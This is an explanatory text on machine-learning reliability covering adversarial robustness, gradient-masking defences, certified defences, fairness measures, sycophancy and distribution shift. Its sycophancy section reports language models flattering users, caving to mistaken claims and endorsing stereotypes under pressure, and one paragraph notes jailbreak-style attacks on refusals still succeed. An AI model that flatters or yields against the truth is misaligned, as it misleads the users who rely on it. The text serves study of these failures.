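The two explanations may describe one process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition because they had fewer features to represent. The set-up nearly guaranteed this result. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and the attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of the average length of the input vector, which is several times the largest possible value of a weak feature.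 No network could have recovered the weak features under attack. It is still unknown whether real classifiers drop features in the same way.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training has two steps that repeat. The software searches for the change that most increases the model's error on each training image, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

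*minimum over θ of the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]*

where f is the model with weights θ, and L is its error when the correct answer is y.

The effect is easiest to see in the linear classifier. The worst change within a budget of ε per input lowers the score of the correct class by

*ε × sum of the sizes of the weights*

With 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 1. A classifier with a single weight of 1 on one reliable input would lose only 0.01. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong features over many faint ones, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. The remaining features aren't necessarily the ones people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet models, concludes that robust models need not categorise images as people do.

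The search adds a lot of computation to training because each step needs another pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training. Its method reduces this by training first on small images with a one-step search, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step search.

Training with a one-step search throughout takes even less compute, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained this way with a budget of 12/255 classified 80.2% of images correctly when they were unchanged and 0% under a strong attack. A developer who tested the model only on unchanged images would not notice the problem.

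### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives. Many early defences looked strong only because they stopped the gradient search from working. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying the image. A tiny change to one pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search fails. The harmful changes still exist, and a tester who knows about the rounding can find them by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. If a defence relies on random choices, the tester can average the gradient over many of them.

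An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to get past defences that depended on what they named "obfuscated gradients".

The same mistake still happens. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from a network's inner layers on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be 62% with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The changes that fooled it also looked to people like the wrong class, which suggested that the defence worked. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions were hiding the gradient. Adaptive attacks reduced robust accuracy to 11%.

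Researchers responded with standard tests such as AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning: two gradient searches that use different measures of error, one search for the smallest harmful change, and one method that uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. Measured robustness depends on the test. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under a 50-step PGD search but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

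RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites people to submit adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's warnings suggest that a score is too high. A fixed set of attacks can't suit every new defence, so a high AutoAttack score for an unusual design is weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried an adaptive attack on it.

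### Guarantees from random noise

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no change within some distance can alter the answer. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change this answer can withstand. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two likeliest classes have probabilities p[A] and p[B] on noisy copies, the certified radius is

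*R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p[A]) − Φ⁻¹(p[B]))*

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, p[A] is 0.9 and p[B] is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

*R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64*

No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the probability of class A can fall from 0.9 to no lower than 0.75. If the attacker moves it by 0.64, the probability can fall to 0.5, and class A is no longer guaranteed to have the majority.

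A radius of 0.64 is small when the change is spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change with a length of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers equal changes of less than 3/255 to every value. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, with about 150,000 values, it covers less than half of one brightness step per value. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

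The probabilities are also estimates, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer chooses in advance. The system may have to classify thousands of noisy copies to certify one answer.

Another kind of certified defence limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, but this lowers accuracy. In the results that *LipShiFT* (2025) collects, several such models classify about 72% to 79% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, far below what ordinary classifiers achieve.

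### The best results so far

The highest robust accuracies come from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench's models and listed the 2024 model MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported very close robust accuracy and better accuracy on unchanged images. The best ImageNet result appears to be from Wang and colleagues (January 2024), who trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. All these scores use AutoAttack and the maximum norm.

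| Test and budget | Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

For comparison, Bunzel reports that the best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. So even the best robust models are somewhat less accurate on normal images, and an attacker can still make them fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than a quarter of ImageNet images.

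### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary version would have been. Bunzel estimated this for 184 models by matching each to an ordinary model with the same or a related design. The average loss of accuracy on unchanged images was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On two of the four leaderboards, the best model was 0.4 points more accurate than its match. The averages are approximate because Bunzel used a related design for about half of the matches, where no figure for the exact one was available.

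Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests that some loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, because if some predictive features are fragile, a robust model has to do without them. But they also describe artificial data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, even though ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. In principle, if images of different classes are always more than twice the budget apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any allowed change, but finding that classifier is difficult.

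Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is due to a shortage of data. One of their models, trained adversarially on only the original CIFAR-10 images, classified 77.2% of unchanged images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under the PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. More data would not have raised both so much if accuracy and robustness were simply opposed.

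The setting β controls how heavily training penalises a model for changing its output under attack. In one set of experiments, raising β from 2 to 3 lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Raising it further lowered both. Developers therefore lose ordinary accuracy when they train for robustness today, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for natural images.

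### Changes that training left out

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the model trained on. For example, a linear classifier that puts all its weight on one input is protected against an attacker who can move every input by 0.01. But if the attacker can instead change one input by 1, that classifier's score can move by 1, while the score of a classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each would move by only 0.01.

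Real models have a similar weakness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 models against attacks that change only 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. Robust accuracy fell below 10% for a model trained against changes limited in the maximum norm and for another trained against changes limited in the Euclidean norm. It stayed above 30% for a model trained against changes to a few pixels.

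Protection against one type of budget sometimes carries over to others. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only against the maximum norm, but its robust accuracy was 70.4% against a Euclidean budget of 2 and 46.7% when the budget limited the sum of all the changes.

The defence also fails against a larger budget of the same kind. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Developers have to guess what kind of changes attackers will make and how large the changes will be, and real attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound. A patch stuck on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

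### Language models

For language models, the allowed changes are much harder to define. Adding "not" to an essay can reverse its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Without a good measure of distance, it is unclear how large a change models should be trained to withstand, and certifying a model against all changes within a fixed distance would not guarantee what users care about.

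An attacker may also want something other than a wrong label, such as text that the developer has trained the model to refuse to write. The attacker then has no reason to keep the input close to an ordinary one. Developers train language models on known attacks and filter their inputs and outputs. This makes attacks harder, but determined testers still succeed, and a low success rate for known attacks does not guarantee that new ones will fail.

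## Errors that lean in one direction

A system's errors can lean the same way across a whole class of inputs, even without an attacker. This is called directional error. For example, System B marks essays in one dialect too low, even though the students who wrote them only want a fair mark. Directional error differs from bias, which concerns a single input. A system that scores half its essays too high and half too low by the same amount is biased on every essay, but its errors have no overall direction.

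### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose two programs each score 100 essays, and each gives an essay the same score on every run.

| | Errors | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Total of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 50 essays 6 points too high, 50 essays 6 points too low | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| System E | all 100 essays 2 points too low | 2 | −2 | −200 |

System D is worse for a student with one essay, because all the error in both systems is bias, and the squared bias is 36 for System D and 4 for System E.

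Adding scores together changes the comparison. Suppose a final grade is the total score for n essays, and System D is equally likely to score each essay too high or too low. Its errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about 6 × √n points. System E's errors never cancel, so its total is off by 2 × n points. Both formulas give 18 points for nine essays, but for 36 essays System D's total is off by about 36 points and System E's by 72.

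A lean that affects everyone equally may do little harm. If System E marks every student's essays, they all lose two points per essay and their ranking stays the same. The harm is greater when the pass mark is fixed, or when only some students lose points.

### Measuring the direction

The simplest measure is

*mean signed error = average of (score given − correct score)*

A model's average signed error can be zero overall even when its errors lean in one direction within each subgroup. If it scores essays from one school two points too high and an equal number of essays from another school two points too low, the errors cancel. Testers therefore compute the average for each subgroup.

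For pass-or-fail marks, they compare two error rates:

*false negative rate = deserving essays that fail ÷ all deserving essays*

*false positive rate = undeserving essays that pass ÷ all undeserving essays*

Accuracy alone does not distinguish a group where every mistake is a wrongful fail from one where every mistake is a wrongful pass.

These measures require correct answers. A paired test can do without them. The tester changes one cue that should not matter, such as the student's name, and records which way the mark moves:

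*lean = share of marks that rise − share that fall*

The lean can be zero even when many marks change, as can the accuracy gap between two wordings. A paired test can show that a name affects the mark, but not which of the two marks is right.

### Skewed samples

Training lowers the average error over all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a program predicts an essay's score from its spelling and grammar, and can add one fixed correction to every score. The prediction is already right for 900 essays in the standard dialect, but five points too low for 100 essays in another. The correction with the smallest squared error is the average of what the essays need:

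*(900 × 0 + 100 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.5*

Standard essays now score 0.5 points too high, and the others score 4.5 points too low. The mean signed error over all 1,000 essays is zero.

A more flexible program could learn a separate correction for the second dialect if it had enough examples to recognise that dialect. The errors lean in one direction here because applying the majority's pattern to the minority's essays scores them too low. A shortage of examples alone doesn't determine which way errors lean.

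Groups with equal accuracy can also differ in how easily small changes cause errors. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which a classifier gets every point right, but an attacker who can change inputs only by a limited amount could cause errors on 70% of one subgroup and only 30% of another. When they tested image classifiers, including ones trained on faces, they found less robust subgroups in almost every case. They attribute this to both the data and the complicated boundaries that networks learn, so a balanced sample might not be enough to fix it.

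### Proxy labels

A proxy label is something easy to record that stands in for what the developers want to predict. If the proxy's errors lean in one direction, even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly will make the same errors.

In the best-known case, American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

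Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The program didn't use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse treatment within the health system.

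To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also refer patients, but their referrals corrected only a small part of the gap.

### Feedback that rewards agreement

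Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should not. It is a directional error because the answers lean towards what the user seems to want.

Developers commonly train assistants on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people choose agreeable responses slightly too often, the assistant can learn to agree too much.

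In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five assistants of the time. The assistants commented more positively on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the prompt included "I really like", and more negatively on the same text when it included "I really dislike". When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

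They then looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of responses. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The preference model for Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation for 95% of misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so feedback can't be the only cause.

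In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had been flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A later statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard test results looked good and users in a trial liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

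Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared how agreeable the chosen and rejected responses were in three collections of human preferences. The share of pairs where the chosen response was more agreeable exceeded the share where it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right. For false moral claims, it ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement to 2.3 points against.

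A small preference can still matter, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model towards whatever earns more reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related mechanism by training a small model with an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness than when the instructions played those values down. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers chose values likely to produce it.

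*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), a study of tag questions, tested open models after each stage of training and found a larger effect. Initially, telling OLMo 3.1 32B which option the user preferred raised its agreement by 19 points, but after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it raised agreement by 42 points. This is good evidence that preference training can increase sycophancy, though other developers may use different methods.

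### How far current models lean

Recent models still give in to users, but how much depends heavily on the test. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 conversations began with a false factual assumption, and another began with a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the user's claim by the fifth and twenty-fifth turns.

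| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual results include 2 to 8 conversations per model where the first answer already lacked the correct position. Few real users would argue for 25 turns with a new argument each time, so these figures don't estimate everyday failure rates. They show that a short test can make a model look much firmer than it is. In models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns where the model gave in, so the model often didn't give in out of ignorance.

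Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models 1,000 personal conflicts from an internet forum, each told separately from both sides, and asked whether the narrator was at fault. They counted a response pair as sycophantic if the model cleared both narrators. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through its developer interface but only 43.0% in its consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A model that rarely blames anyone would also score badly, so the test may overstate how much models favour the user.

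Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and counted how often they endorsed each option. Many newer models were less likely to agree with a suggestion that ended in "right?" than with one posed as a neutral question. Among GPT models, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. When the user stated a preference, however, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The newer models seem to resist the "right?" phrasing more than they resist agreeing with the user.

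The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. Models agreed with "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, and "right?" lowered this by 7.1 points. They agreed with "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time, and "right?" lowered this by 17.0 points. A sycophancy score measured against one neutral wording therefore can't show on its own how far a model leans. Comparing two cues in the same sentence is safer. With the first wording, replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement in 103 of 106 models.

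Sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further toward what they already favored. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money, and recorded which way each person was leaning. A chatbot then offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learned something from the advice and allowed for its slant. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence, so users did not fully discount the extra slant. When a decision is automated and uses the chatbot's answers directly, there is no user to allow for the slant.

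### Remedies and what they need

Reweighting gives examples from a small group more influence during training. If both dialects in the earlier example get equal total weight, the fixed correction becomes 2.5 points. Standard essays then score 2.5 points too high and the others 2.5 points too low, while the average squared error over all 1,000 rises from 2.25 to 6.25. Reweighting only shifts error from one dialect to the other here, because the program still can't treat them differently. The method works better with a flexible model and enough examples from each group, and it requires the developer to know each example's group.

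When the label causes the error, a better label removes the cause. The maker of the hospital program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The better label has to be measurable, and a program that predicts it may do worse on the old goal. In a separate experiment, the 3% of patients ranked highest by a program that predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% when the program predicted chronic conditions.

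Correction by subgroup adjusts the model's output without changing the model. Teachers could re-mark a sample of dialect essays, find that the program scores them 4.5 points too low on average, and add 4.5 points to the score of each future dialect essay. This requires trustworthy marks for the sample and a way to identify the dialect of each new essay. It also corrects only the average. If half the dialect essays were scored nine points too low and the other half correctly, the adjustment would leave every score wrong by 4.5 points.

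Developers can also train on counterfactual pairs, two versions of an input that differ only in an irrelevant cue and have the same correct answer. To reduce sycophancy, they might pair a question from a user who favours one answer with the same question from a user who favours another. They need to know the cue in advance and be sure it is irrelevant. The training may also correct the model's response only to the cues it includes. Parikh warns that a model trained on questions like "right?" would seem fixed when tested on them, while it still gave way to tentative users.

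The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to change what feedback rewards. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses this way gave less sycophantic answers than choosing by the ordinary scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from a more representative group of people and rebalancing the data where users' claims are wrong. Since its 2025 failure, OpenAI has committed to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

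All of these depend on someone being able to tell when the user is wrong. Rewarding disagreement alone would make the model err in the other direction, by rejecting correct claims.

### Where repetition and testing fail

Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove bias, and majority voting does little better. When Klem and Peters presented each conflict to the consumer apps three times, the three results were either all sycophantic or all not sycophantic in 91.4% of cases. In the other 8.6%, one of the three runs disagreed with the other two, so majority voting would change only about 3% of all results.

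A test can't reveal a lean that its own labels share. The error it measures is

*score − label = (score − correct score) − (label − correct score)*

If the program and the teachers who marked the test essays both score essays in a dialect 4.5 points too low, the measured error is zero. The hospital program passed a similar test, in which the labels shared its bias. At the median risk score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the predictions looked fair when checked against cost. The problem showed only when they were compared with patients' health. A larger test set with the same labels would have given a more precise result but still not revealed the problem.

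### Measures that cannot all hold

Even with correct labels, some measures of equal treatment conflict. A dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, made this clear. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were more likely to get a risk score that was wrongly high, while White defendants were more likely to get one that was wrongly low. Others replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

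Suppose a program labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk, and the groups reoffend at different rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People with a high-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reoffenders the program misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Others with a high-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

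The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk in Group 1 as in Group 2. To raise Group 2's rate to 20%, the program would have to label 12 more of its non-reoffenders high risk. Only 16 of the 32 people labeled high risk in Group 2 would then reoffend, so people with that label would have an 80% chance of reoffending in Group 1 and a 50% chance in Group 2.

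Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for programs that output probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

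A short argument shows why these conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of those who do, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

*p = p × y + (1 − p) × x*

which rearranges to

*p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y)*

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the groups have nearly equal rates or prediction is nearly perfect. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result for programs that predict reoffending.

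The main reply is that unequal error rates don't by themselves show that a program is faulty. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper (2016) argued that the differences ProPublica found followed directly from applying a program without predictive bias to groups with different rates of reoffending. On this view, people should choose the measure that fits the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing patients' health at the same score, because the score determined who got help. In a court that punishes high-risk defendants more harshly, wrongly high scores cause more of the harm. Chouldechova accepts that a program without predictive bias can still have unequal effects in such a court.

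This reply is sound if the recorded rates are correct, but they may not be. Courts have records of arrests, not of every offence, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that measured crime partly reflects heavier scrutiny of some groups. Some of the difference in recorded rates may therefore come from using arrests as a proxy label for offences, and a different fairness measure would not correct that.

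## Worse performance on data unlike the training data

System C marks 95% of essays correctly when they come from schools like those in its training data, and 45% when they come from other schools. The software is the same, so the drop in accuracy comes from the change in the essays. How large such a drop is, and whether anyone can predict it, depends on what has changed.

### What can change

A distribution gives the probability P(x, y) that an input x occurs together with a correct answer y. There are two ways to split it:

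*P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)*

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how often y is the correct answer to it. P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(x | y) is how often inputs with that answer look like x. Researchers name a shift after the part that changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. (A covariate is an input variable.) For example, a district takes in rural schools whose students write about different subjects, but teachers mark by the same standard everywhere.
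- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. During an epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. An exam board raises its standard, so an essay that would have passed last year now fails.

Label shift can change the best answer for the same input. Suppose 5% of patients have flu in summer and 30% have it in winter. In both seasons, 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. A patient with a fever then has a 30% chance of having flu in summer and a 77% chance in winter. A program that learned from summer patients would miss many winter cases.

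### Predicting the loss from old data

When the share of essays from unfamiliar schools grows from 10% to 50%, System C's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The district could have predicted this from its old test set by giving each essay an importance weight:

*w(x) = P[new](x) ÷ P[old](x)*

Essays from familiar schools fall from 90% of the total to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56. Essays from unfamiliar schools rise from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. The old test set has 855 correct marks on familiar essays and 45 on unfamiliar ones. After weighting, these count as 475 and 225, for a total of 700 out of 1,000. Developers can use the same weights in training to emphasize the kinds of input the model will receive most often.

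The method works only if every input that can occur in the new setting can also occur in the old one, and the correct answers follow the same rule in both. If the old test set had no essays from unfamiliar schools, their weight would be 0.5 ÷ 0, and the accuracy estimated from the remaining essays would be 95%. Having only a few such essays may still make the estimate imprecise. With 100 of them, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and with ten, the margin is about 15.

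Concept shift violates the second condition. If P(x) stays the same, every importance weight is 1, so weighting changes nothing. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compared label shift and concept shift in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests the system was not built to handle rose to 30% of the total, its accuracy on the requests it answered fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A concept shift of 5% was harder to repair. Bringing accuracy back to 91.3% required newly labelled examples, and the system then answered only about half as many requests as before. With a shift of 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

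### A limit on the error

Importance weights give an estimate, but a developer may want a guarantee. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one. Let S be the old setting, T the new one, h the trained classifier, and H the set of classifiers the developer could have chosen. Then

*error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

The middle term, ½ d, measures how different the inputs in S and T are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on S and error on T that any single classifier in H achieves.

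To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint classifier. If h is wrong about an input from T, then either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on T is at most ½ d higher than on S. On S, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most the sum of its error on S, ½ d, and λ, which is the sum of the errors of h\* on S and T.

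The district can estimate the middle term without any marks from the new schools. It trains a second classifier to tell new essays from old ones. (Strictly, this has to be a classifier that marks where two members of H disagree.) If the best one flags 80% of the new essays and 20% of the old ones, ½ d is 0.6. System C's error at familiar schools is 5%. If λ were 10%, the bound would be

*0.05 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.75*

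System C's actual error at unfamiliar schools is 55%, which is within the bound, but so is any other error up to 75%.

λ is the larger difficulty, because nobody can compute an error on the new essays without knowing their correct marks. A small distance between the two sets of inputs does not make up for the missing marks. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with a simple example in which inputs are placed along a line in tiny steps. The training inputs sit on odd-numbered steps, and their correct answer is 0. The new inputs sit on even-numbered steps, and their correct answer is 1. The two sets of inputs look almost the same, and no input has two different answers, so this counts as covariate shift. But a classifier that is perfect on the training data gets nearly every new input wrong. If the new inputs' correct answer were 0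 instead, the developer would have the same data, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that a model can fail on new data even if the new inputs are similar to the training inputs and the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, an assumption called covariate shift. Under covariate shift, success is also not guaranteed when some classifier does well on both the training data and the new data, if the inputs are too different. Importance weighting, which reweights the training examples to match the new inputs, can greatly improve accuracy on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks can't be distinguished without labels for the new data.

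The example is contrived, and accuracy is often predictable in practice. *ALSA* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy on new data from its output scores alone, with an average error below 10% on every dataset tested. It also acknowledges that no method can be right under all conditions. A simpler option is for the district to pay teachers to mark 100 essays from the unfamiliar schools. They would find that the model's accuracy on those essays is about 45%, give or take ten points.

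Accuracy does not always drop sharply on data far from the training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied a type of model for tabular data and proved that it gives the same answer to every input far enough from its training data. Its accuracy on those inputs depends on how often that answer is right. On census data, a constant answer of "low income" was more accurate for women than the model's usual predictions, because fewer women in the data had high incomes. The model did badly on data about forests at unfamiliar elevations.

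### Ways to test for it

To measure the loss in performance, testers need labelled data that differ from the training data in a known way. The test sets that Recht and colleagues re-collected differ only mildly, and much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet probably came from how they selected images. They matched new images to old ones using labellers' ratings, and noise in those ratings let in harder images. Correcting for this leaves about 3.6 percentage points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

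Image corruptions take less work to create, because a program can add them to an existing test set. CIFAR-10-C, for instance, applies 19 kinds, including fog, brightness changes and random noise. Corruptions still affect large pretrained models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), an effect like looking through frosted glass lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, by 9.4%. Testers can control how severe a corruption is, but a model that performs well on images with artificial noise may still fail on photographs from a new camera.

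WILDS is a collection of benchmarks in which the differences between training and test data arose naturally. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of its tasks. One is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Another is to identify animals in photographs from new camera traps. The third uses satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and scores models only on their accuracy in the region of the world where they perform worst.

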